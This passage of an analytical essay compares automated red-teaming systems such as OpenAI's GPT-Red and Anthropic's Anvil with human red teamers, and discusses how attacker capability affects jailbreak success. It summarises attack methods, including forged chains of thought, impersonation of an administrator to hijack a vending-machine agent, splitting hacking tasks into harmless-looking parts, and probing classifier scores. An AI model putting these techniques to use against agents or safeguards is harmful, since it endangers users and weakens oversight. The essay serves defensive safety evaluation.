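Even an attacker that tailors its attacks perfectly gains little from finding a second weakness in the same defender. It is rewarded for breaking that defender, and its best attack is enough to do so. Training against many defenders should therefore make an attacker better at finding some flaw in an unfamiliar model. It does less to raise *c*, the chance that an attempt bears on a particular flaw, if the model also has a bigger one.

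### How varied are GPT-Red's attacks?

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red shows "strong diversity" even within a single scenario, but they base this on reading the attacks. They don't report a self-BLEU score, cosine distance or count of strategies. Because OpenAI keeps the attacker internal, outsiders cannot calculate these measures.

The published examples are mixed evidence about how varied GPT-Red's attacks are. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks, with goals that range from stealing credentials to inserting a false payment instruction into a document. At least three of the eight use versions of a trick OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Eight examples are too few to establish how often GPT-Red uses this trick, but they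 are consistent with an attacker whose goals vary more than its methods.

To measure resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI collected test attacks from several training runs. One run had specialised in fake chains of thought, another in fake conversations meant to override the system message, and a third in short, oddly formatted messages that exploit ambiguous rules. This suggests that individual runs became narrow, at least sometimes, and that the collection was varied because it combined them. Other developers could copy this approach, since training several attackers separately doesn't require defining novelty.

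The fake chain of thought is also the best evidence that self-play can discover something new, although people found it too. It appeared only late in training, after simpler attacks that demanded the model ignore earlier instructions, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* reports that researchers who call it chain-of-thought forgery used it to win OpenAI's red-teaming hackathon in August 2025, around the time GPT-Red is said to have found it. Reaching the edge of what human experts knew is impressive for a trained attacker, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red can go beyond them.

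### Tests against people, GPT-5.5 and a vending machine

The scenarios for OpenAI's best-known comparison came from outside the company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The attempts were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material that the agent reads. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

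The first section's comparison, in which GPT-Red did better against GPT-5.1 than people or GPT-5.5 did, was based on this competition. Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the competition inside OpenAI and removed the human attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, even though it had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

It is unclear what the 13% measures, but Wallace and colleagues probably reran individual human attacks from the competition. If they did, they compared finished human attacks, some perhaps written for other models, with attacks that GPT-Red had been able to revise against GPT-5.1 itself. This would also explain why GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it. The 13% cannot be the competition's success rate per attempt, because no model's rate was above 8.5%. It is also unlikely to be the share of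 scenarios that people broke at least once. If people had spread their attempts evenly, they would have made about 500 on each model in each scenario, which would probably have broken far more than 13%.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is cleaner because the two models differ mainly in their training. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, and both could use the same tool to test drafts. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of calls to the target, and it tended to make more calls.

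A second test used ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could move between tasks and apply what it learned on one to the next. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Ten tasks is a small sample, and OpenAI designed them. Still, the two attackers differed only on the hard tasks, which suggests that the training improved *e*, the attacker's ability to carry an attack through, and not just its speed.

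The third target was a real product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false information to its message so that the message appeared to come from a trusted administrator.

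Pretending to be an administrator is an old trick. GPT-Red's contribution was to test many versions until one worked and then transfer it to a system it had not practised on directly. This is useful to developers because real attackers also keep trying, but it shows skill at execution more than a wide range of ideas. Wallace and colleagues also had a good simulation of the agent, which an outside attacker might have to build first.

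### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its products. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train several previous models. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster than defenders trained against attackers with fixed weights, and ended up more robust.

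The results for GPT-5.6 depend a great deal on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Who wrote them | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | below 4% of attempts |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | from 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | competitors | 0% |
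| 1,810 attacks from arenas held in early 2026 | outside attackers | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

The second row is not comparable with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1, because the 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke, while the figure for GPT-5.6 is a rate per attempt. The success rate per attempt fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, so the improvement is real, but it is smaller than a drop from 84% to 4% would suggest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave separate rates for indirect attacks on the three models: 3.77% for Sol (the most capable), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

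A low average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate on one type of attack. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks overall, but on about 4% of a set of strong fake chains of thought. That is still an improvement on GPT-5.1, which failed on about 95% of the same set.

The main weakness of the first three rows is that GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and testing. If GPT-Red never uses a strategy, GPT-5.6 did not learn to resist it and the tests did not check for it. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the tests harder by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case, though scoring errors mean that even a perfect model might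 not reach 100%. So what it learned did carry over to new tasks, but far from completely. These tests still have the original weakness, because GPT-Red wrote their attacks too.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one apparent success that turned out to be a scoring error. This is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than how to recognise GPT-Red's style. But people wrote those attacks for older models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6's responses, so a person attacking GPT-5.6 directly might do better. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red's results do not show it is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red misses.

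More recent outside attacks succeeded more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its arenas in early 2026. With 15 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%, averaged over harmful behaviours. A higher rate is not surprising, because Gray Swan chose the attacks and they covered coding and computer use as well as the simpler tool tasks in the 2025 set. Still, resisting all of the previous year's human attacks was a poor guide to resisting the next year's.

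The successor model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with the same approach, provides a rough check on how much the shared attacker matters. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. That assumption is crude and the two sets of attacks differ in many ways, but the larger improvement on OpenAI's tests is what one would expect if training on GPT-Red's attacks helps most against similar attacks.

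Jailbreaks are a clearer case of robustness to one kind of attack not carrying over to others. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues list all three as areas for future work. The difference shows in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91% of a set of known prompt injections aimed at search and function calling, compared with about 70% for GPT-5.4, but it did about as well as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreaks. Similarly, the defenders that Liu and colleagues trained on single messages improved least against an attacker that planned whole conversations.

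OpenAI has since changed how it tests for this. For GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that had not helped produce training data. OpenAI also used separate attackers, quite different from the ones in training, for multi-turn conversations, and Astra did better than its predecessors against those too. An independently trained attacker is still a language model from the same company and may share some of GPT-Red's blind spots, but it might find failures that GPT-Red would miss.

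## Attackers weaker than their targets

GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, rarely broke the newer GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 may have had few flaws left, or the attacker may no longer have been good enough to find them. The same doubt arises whenever the target is more capable than the model or person testing it.

The capability gap is the attacker's general ability minus the target's on a stated measure, such as an exam score, so it is negative when the attacker is weaker. In terms of the four factors from the first section, a weak attacker may not generate a strategy relevant to the flaw (*c*), or it may generate one and carry it out badly (*e*).

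An attacker's general ability is likely to matter for several reasons. An attack over many turns takes planning, because an early message may have to prepare for a much later request. Many attacks also rely on persuasion, and the attacker has to predict how the target will read each message, which is hard if the target notices things that the attacker doesn't. Some goals are also difficult tasks. 智东西 reports that when Anvil tries to get a guarded Claude model to carry out a hacking task, it often splits the task into smaller, harmless-looking ones and completes them one at a time. An attacker that doesn't understand the task can't split it up sensibly.

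### Six hundred pairs of models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of the capability gap between attacker and target. They tested 22 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, as attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. The targets included the same open models and several closed ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first fine-tuned nearly all the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that attackers' refusals would not distort the results.

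Each attacker pursued 50 goals from HarmBench using up to four published methods. PAIR revises an attack after each reply. TAP does the same but branches, keeping the two most promising attempts in each round. PAP draws on a list of persuasion techniques and does not revise. Crescendo builds up to the forbidden request over a conversation. Each method made 24 or 25 attempts per goal, and a separate judge model scored every reply. The success rate is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers used the rate from the best method.

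They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law. The best attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 62%. An attacker's average success over all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). Kritz and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. In an early version of their study, the most successful of the models they persuaded to attack GPT-4o were Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both among the most capable models of their time.

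The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly as the target's score approached 62%, then fell sharply beyond that point, where the target outscored every attacker. At gaps about as wide as that between a model scoring 15% and one scoring 85%, attackers never succeeded on more than a fifth of the goals.

All four methods require the attacker to write in a set format, and an attempt in the wrong format counted as a failure. Some of the weakest attackers failed for this reason, and the smallest models also tended to become incoherent or repetitive after the fine-tuning. The lowest results therefore partly reflect whether a model can follow instructions at all.

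The pattern does not seem to depend on HarmBench. Panfilov and colleagues repeated the PAIR attacks on ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests, and success rose with the attacker's exam score at a similar rate. Every attacker did better on ClearHarm than on HarmBench, which is surprising because ClearHarm is meant to represent catastrophic risks.

### A prediction from the curve

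To describe the gap mathematically, Panfilov and colleagues converted exam scores to logits. The logit of a proportion *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, so it stretches out differences near the top of the scale. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

They then fitted a straight line for each target:

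logit(success rate) = *k*·δ + *b*

Here *k* is how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* determines the success of an attacker as able as the target. When converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted success against the closed models well.

To forecast success rates, they used a median line across targets, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, and assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. If a future target scores 95%, the logit of the attacker's score is 2.18 and the logit of the target's is 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, which corresponds to a success rate of 11%. The third column of the table gives this and three other predictions for the same attacker.

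| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Success, published line | Success, medians of separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% | 98% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% | 9% |

The last column is there because the published line may underestimate attackers. The paper also lists the slope and intercept for 27 of the targets. Panfilov and colleagues excluded four of these from their forecast as outliers, and 19 of the other 23 have intercepts above zero. The median slope is 1.45 and the median intercept is 1.23. With those values, the human attacker would still break more than half of the goals against the target that scores 95%.

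The separate fits appear to use only two of the four attack methods, but that cannot explain the difference. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair, so adding methods could only raise the success rate. They also describe attackers as "highly effective" as long as the attackers match the target, which fits 77% better than 31%. Both versions predict a steep decline, but they differ considerably on when red teaming by people would stop being worthwhile.

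The curve also fits the most capable targets worst. The gap accounts for 82% of the variation in success against Qwen2.5-32B but only 29% against o3, and the slope for o3 is 1.01, well below the median. If later models resemble o3, success will fall more slowly than the forecast implies.

### What an exam score leaves out

An exam score is only a rough measure of how well a model resists attacks. The four outliers, all early Llama models from Meta, were far harder to break than their scores predict. Llama 2 7B and another small model, Vicuna 7B, score 21% and 22% on MMLU-Pro, but the fitted lines give the best attacker a success rate of about 93% against Vicuna and 12% against Llama 2. Both targets were far weaker than the attacker, so the difference must come from something other than capability, most likely safety training. This robustness had a drawback, since Llama 2 models were also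 known for refusing harmless requests. Meta's later models returned to the general trend.

In a more recent example, Anthropic had Anvil try to make guarded models reveal their hidden reasoning, and counted the requests it took for half of the sessions to get a substantial leak. With the latest classifiers, this took 9,003 requests for Opus 5.5 but only 3,764 for Fable 5.1, although Fable is Anthropic's more capable line. With older classifiers, the figures were 2,631 and 1,254. Improving the classifiers roughly tripled the number of requests needed for each model, without any change in the model's general ability.

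Still, a developer can use a target's ability to defend it better. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it replies. Because the same model does both jobs, the assessments improve as the models do. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while raising false alarms on 1%. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, but it makes a long series of attempts riskier for an outsider. Anthropic had to build this deliberately, so it doesn't show that capable models defend themselves automatically.

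The exam is also a rough measure of attacking ability. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in the social sciences, in which they include psychology, health and philosophy, than with its scores in science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, and they want developers to measure those skills before releasing a model. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause and that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

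Two other explanations are possible. The four attack methods imitate human red teamers, who rely heavily on persuasion, so other types of attack might depend on other skills. The science scores may also be less reliable. After the fine-tuning that removed refusals, Qwen2.5-32B's chemistry score rose from 31% to 49%, and two smaller Qwen models gained more than ten points in both chemistry and engineering. The models are unlikely to have learned that much chemistry from a small set of harmful examples. If the scores partly reflect something else, such as how a model formats its answers, they will correlate less strongly with success at attacking.

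### The argument about fixed attackers

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the curve that human red teaming will lose its effectiveness once models surpass human ability. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker's success depends on the capability gap between it and its target.
2. If an attacker's ability stays fixed, the gap will widen as developers release better models.
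3. Any fixed attacker, including a human one, will therefore eventually fail.

The evidence for the first premise is good, but it comes from attackers that were not trained to attack, had about 25 attempts per goal with each method, and could use only the target's replies and their own scores for those replies. A weak attacker can do much better if any of these conditions changes.

### Reasoning and training

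Reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before they answer, should be better than other models at planning an attack. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) had four of them (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) try to jailbreak other models through conversation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports an overall success rate of 97.14%.

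Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were the cheaper versions of their makers' models, so an attacker evidently did not have to be the most capable model available. But an overall rate combines easy and difficult targets, so it does not measure the chance that a weaker model will break a stronger one. Hagendorff and colleagues used the term "alignment regression" for a related problem, in which better reasoning makes models better at undoing other models' safety training. That supports the first premise for attackers, since more capable ones were more dangerous.

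Training a model specifically to attack is a more serious challenge to the premise, because it improves attacks without necessarily improving exam scores. The Microsoft experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues gives some idea of how much attacks improve. Training raised their Qwen2.5-14B attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 60% of goals to 91%, a rise of 1.9 on the logit scale. With the published slope of 1.73, an untrained attacker would have to narrow its capability gap with the target by 1.1 logits to improve as much. A version of the same Qwen model scores 52% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have to reach about 77%, far above any attacker in the study of 600 pairs.

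This conversion is rough because the slope comes from other attack methods and mostly from other targets. But even before training, the Qwen attacker succeeded on 60% of goals against a much more capable target, while the published line predicts only 31% for an attacker as capable as its target.

The survey also describes "investigator agents", models trained with reinforcement learning to find inputs that make a target behave in a specified way. Investigators with only one billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models. A model of about that size without this training scored 19% on MMLU-Pro, and the published line would give it a 0.3% success rate against a target scoring 80%.

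The strategies the investigators discovered, such as repetition and placing a summary before the request, may explain how such small models succeeded. A model doesn't need much insight into psychology to use these tricks, and it can find them by trial and error if it is rewarded for attempts that work. Training can therefore replace some of the ability an untrained attacker would need to devise an attack.

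Panfilov and colleagues accept that training could produce a jump in an attacker's ability that an exam score would not capture, but they point out that attackers trained on one target often do badly against newer ones. The NVIDIA study by Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar weakness with new goals, on which training raised success only from 21% to 29%. A trained attacker may therefore need further training for each new target, and it can learn only if some of its attempts succeed, because otherwise every attempt earns the same reward.

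GPT-Red outperforms GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, which shows that training also helps large attackers. The first premise is more plausible if it refers to skill at attacking, which includes general ability, but there is no test of that skill that works across all models.

### More queries, better tools and more access

An attacker that rarely succeeds can also try more often. In the worked example, the human-level attacker broke 11% of goals against a target that scored 95%. If it made 25 attempts per goal and all goals were equally difficult, it would need about 510 attempts per goal to break 90% of them. Goals differ in difficulty, however, so the power law from Feng and colleagues gives a better estimate. With α at 0.4, extrapolating from 25 attempts gives about 6,000 attempts per goal.

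An automated attacker can make 6,000 attempts at a single goal, which would exhaust a person. In the hardest of its hacking tests, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task. Most of its hacking tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards multiplied the effort required by up to 28 but did not stop the attacks. An outsider making that many attempts would risk losing their account, which is not a concern for a developer testing its own product. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated search that broke leading safeguard classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so getting past such defences does not always require a strong attacker model.

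More attempts do not help with a flaw that depends on an idea a weak model never has, because *c* is then zero.

Tools can make each attempt more likely to succeed. Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated red teamer on 124 hacking tasks, with similar budgets. The older system could go back to an earlier point in a conversation but had no tool for reading the classifier's scores or for exploring complicated strategies. It completed 75 tasks, and Anvil completed 118. 智东西 does not say whether both systems ran on the same Claude model, so some of the improvement may have come from a better model.

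The scores matter because Anvil spends much of its time looking for the limits of what a classifier will allow. It rewords or translates a request until one version gets through, then moves on to the next part of the task. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five such attempts in a row. With scores, an attacker can rank the attempts and build on the best one, which takes less ability than guessing how the classifier works.

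A developer can give the attacker access to a target's internals or to unfinished versions of its defences, much as Anthropic did for government testers. Internal testers can use this access, which outsiders do not have, to compensate for an attacker that is less capable than its target.

An attacker can also develop attacks on a weaker model and then use them on the stronger target. The evidence that such attacks transfer is mixed. Those that Lee and colleagues developed on a small Gemma model also worked on ten others, but strings found by optimisation often transfer poorly to new models. Attacks probably transfer best when the two models share a weakness, which is less likely if the stronger one has had newer safety training.

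### Anvil on different Claude models

In Anthropic's tests of Anvil, stronger Claude models usually broke through the target's safeguards more often than weaker ones, so tools and queries don't fully replace the attacking model's ability.

So general ability still helps an attacker that has good tools and thousands of queries. This is useful evidence for the first premise because it comes from a modern system, whereas the attackers in the study of 600 pairs were much simpler. But 智东西 reports only the direction of the effect, with no success rate for each Claude model. The result therefore does not show how steeply success rises with the attacker's ability, or whether it drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, as Panfilov and colleagues found.

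For a developer on a limited budget, a model one generation behind may be the better choice for routine testing if it does nearly as well with twice as many queries, but the savings are not worthwhile if it never finds certain flaws.

### Whether the gap has to widen

The second premise looks almost true by definition, since a fixed attacker must fall behind if its targets keep improving, but the size of the gap depends on the scale used to measure it. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the gap. The logarithm of the ratio of the two exam scores, log(*a*/*t*), fitted the data marginally better than the logit version, but they chose the logit version because they expected it to describe very capable models better.

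The choice of scale has a large effect on the forecast. On the logit scale, the gap between attacker and target grows without limit as the target approaches a perfect score, whereas the ratio limits the gap because no target can score above 100%. With the ratio, the largest possible gap for a human attacker who scores 89.8% is log(0.898), or −0.11, the same as between an attacker scoring 62% and a target scoring 69%. Attackers in the study were often still effective at gaps of that size. The available data cannot show which scale is right for targets with near-perfect scores, so the forecast that human attackers will almost always fail partly reflects the choice of scale.

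Attackers can also improve over time. Human testers learn from each other and reuse tricks that worked on earlier goals, which the four methods in the study did not do. They can also use AI models. A developer can replace its automated attacker with every new generation of models, or have a new model attack a copy of itself, which makes the gap between attacker and target zero. The curve then predicts the same success rate for every generation, if safety training stays equally good. The forecast therefore applies mainly to people working without AI help, to outside testers who can get only older models, and to attackers like GPT-Red if their owners stop updating them.

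The only attacker as capable as a developer's most capable model may be the model itself, in which case the developer has to rely on it to make an honest effort to attack itself.

When a fixed attacker succeeds less often against stronger models, those models may have fewer flaws, or they may have as many as before and the attacker no longer finds them. In the study of 600 pairs, stronger attackers broke open models that weaker ones could not, so the second explanation accounts for at least some of the fall in success rates for those models. Every attacker used against the closed models was weaker than its target, so the low success rates against o3 are a lower bound on what a stronger attacker would achieve. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

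## What human red teamers find that models miss

A stronger attacker finds flaws that a weaker one misses, but it does not necessarily think of more kinds of attack. A model may find a failure faster than human red teamers do, find a more serious one, or find a kind they had not thought of. Speed matters to a developer close to a release, and seriousness determines how urgently a flaw needs repair, but neither shows whether the model has overlooked something. An attacker can be fast and effective because it makes many attempts and carries out its strategies well (a high *e*), yet never pick the strategy that a particular flaw requires (a *c* of zero).

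Anthropic's Anvil beat human red teamers on speed in every published comparison and on severity in most of them, but the humans used more strategies.

### How Anvil works

智东西 reports that Anthropic built Anvil on its earlier Investigator Agent tool. Anvil starts several Claude sessions, which attack the target and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can supply opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in a foreign language. Each session then works much like the attacker in the PIN game, with Claude choosing its own line of attack.

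Anthropic wanted a faster tester because attackers can spend weeks or months on a model after its release, while the company has only hours or days to test it beforehand. Human testers were also finding less as the safeguards improved. In one bounty programme, which paid outsiders for finding ways past the biology classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

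### Results against people

Anthropic compared Anvil with people on three kinds of failure: help with biological weapons, help with hacking, and leaks of hidden reasoning.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 24 pairs of question and classifier | best submission from nearly five months of bounties | more severe in 23 pairs, equal in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
| Hacking: 24 pairs of task and model | tried 22 and reported breaking 11, of which 2 met Anthropic's rules | broke all 24, with the first success after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
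| Hidden reasoning | first substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | first substantial leak after 435 requests |

The biology test used three generations of Anthropic's production classifiers and eight questions from bounties the company ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, gives the same result. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when Anthropic compared equal numbers of requests, so volume alone does not explain its lead.

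But a small number of strong attacks could explain much of it. Anvil found three universal jailbreaks, which scored higher than the two best human candidates both on average and in the worst case. One good template could beat the best human submission on all eight questions against a classifier, so an attacker with only a few ideas could win 23 of the 24 comparisons.

In the hacking test, Anvil also broke all the additional tasks that the outside experts had failed to break, including some involving the Firefox browser.

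To test for leaks of hidden reasoning, Anthropic used tasks in mathematics, science and programming, and counted a leak as substantial only if it was complete enough. The experts needed 235 times as many requests as Anvil to get their first leak, though a first success depends partly on luck. If every request had the same small chance of producing a leak, the chance that one of two equally good searchers would need at least *x* times as many requests as the other would be 2/(*x* + 1), which is less than 1% for a factor of 235. Requests within a conversation are not really independent, so this estimate is rough. Better evidence that Anvil was not just lucky is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

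According to 智东西, Anthropic considered the worst leaks on each side about equally severe and described Anvil's advantage as efficiency and coverage.

### Hours, access and incentives

The 24 to 48 hours is clock time for several sessions running at once. Nine sessions of 48 hours add up to 432 hours, about the same as the 430 hours people spent on the biology bounty, so Anvil may have done as much work as they did. Clock time is therefore a poor measure of skill, but it is still the right measure for a developer with a release date, because running more sessions is easier than recruiting more experts.

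The number of requests is also hard to interpret. The experts sent 102,200 requests over the more than 27 hours it took them to find their first leak of hidden reasoning. That is about one per second, so they must have used scripts unless a large group was typing at once. If so, the test compared scripts directed by people with an agent that could think about every reply. Scripts can waste 100,000 requests with little human effort, so the factor of 235 probably exaggerates the difference in skill.

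Anvil could also probe the classifiers' scores. If the human testers could see only what an ordinary customer sees, some of Anvil's lead came from better access, and its speed is a poor guide to how quickly an outsider with the same model could get past the classifiers.

People also respond to what a bounty pays for. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a 2025 announcement, invited experienced red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks. Someone hoping to be paid for one has little reason to spend time on a minor oddity or keep working on a question that looks hopeless, whereas Anvil keeps going until its budget runs out. A comparison with the best human submissions may therefore underestimate what the same people would find if Anthropic paid them by the hour.

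The definition of success had the largest effect in the hacking test. Anthropic did not count breaks that relied on a helper model, which reduced the experts' success rate from 50% of the pairs they tried to 9%. Anvil leads under either definition, but the rule changes the size of its lead. The rule also gives attackers no reason to divide the work between a guarded model and a less guarded one, as the experts did in nine of their 11 breaks.

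Different definitions of success also explain how a classifier can withstand months of testing in one study and fail within two days in another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack drew answers to all eight target queries as detailed as those of an undefended model. An attack that did this for seven queries would have counted as a failure. In the comparison with Anvil, Anthropic scored each question separately, so partial successes counted.

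### Fifty-four strategies

These results don't show whether Anvil used the same strategies as the human red teamers, so Anthropic sampled attack records from both sides of the biology test. Claude described the methods in each sample and sorted them into 54 clusters of similar strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and six only in Anvil's.

The human red teamers used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. Thirty strategies appeared in both samples, which is 63% of the human strategies and 83% of Anvil's. A developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed the other 18 human strategies, a third of the combined list.

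The six strategies that only Anvil used were more effective, though, with a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. One explanation is that most of the human-only strategies were poor, and Claude may have considered and dropped them. If so, missing them does less harm than their number would imply.

The other explanation is that people carried out their ideas less well than Anvil did. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both sides used. If the two sides had been equally skilled, Anvil would have scored higher on 21 or more only about 2% of the time. Some of the 18 human strategies might have scored much higher if Anvil had used them. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil those strategies to start from, much as Kritz and colleagues gave their attackers strategies from human red teamers.

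Even a strategy with a low score can matter to a developer, because it reveals a gap that somebody may later exploit more effectively. A median also doesn't show the best results. Half of the 18 strategies scored 0.38 or more, and some may have scored far higher.

The counts are uncertain. A strategy that appears in 1% of Anvil's sessions has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, so Anvil may use some of the "human-only" strategies, but rarely. The number of clusters also depends on how finely Claude divided the strategies. If it counted four versions of one human trick separately, the human total is too high.

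Using Claude to sort the records could also have obscured some of the human red teamers' ideas. If Claude does not recognise that an unfamiliar attack works differently from the ones it knows, it will put that attack in an existing cluster. It would probably also fail to think of such an attack when running as Anvil, so the sorting would tend to hide the kinds of attack that Anvil misses. Anthropic could check for this by having people, or a model from another company, sort the same records.

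The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists count animals the same way. They trap and mark some, trap again, and see what share of the second catch is already marked. People found 30 of Anvil's 36 strategies, or five-sixths. If they were equally likely to find any strategy, the 48 they found would also be five-sixths of the total, making the total 57.6 and leaving three or four strategies that neither side found.

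This estimate is almost certainly too low. Obvious strategies are easy for both sides to find, and Claude has probably learned from published jailbreaks. Researchers may also have given Anvil some of the shared strategies at the start. This increases the overlap, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

Attacks by real users can also show what a developer's tests have missed. While Anthropic was using Anvil to improve its defences against leaks of hidden reasoning, it also tracked real users' attempts to extract that reasoning. The success rate of these attempts fell from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1, and from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5. Other defences improved over the same period, so Anthropic did not attribute the whole drop to Anvil.

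Outsiders seem to have had methods of attacking Opus 5 that Anthropic's fixed tests did not cover. When Anthropic replayed a set of known attacks, the share that got past its defences fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, yet about one in 12 real attempts on Opus 5 still worked. The difference is only suggestive, because the two rates measure different things and real attackers may also use automation. It is still a good reason to keep comparing test results with actual use.

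### Anthropic's target

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a system like Anvil. In February 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. The goal concerned classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic hoped that such a method would eventually help it stay ahead of attackers working for governments.

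Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after the 24 biology comparisons. It judged that its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, which was the test it had set.

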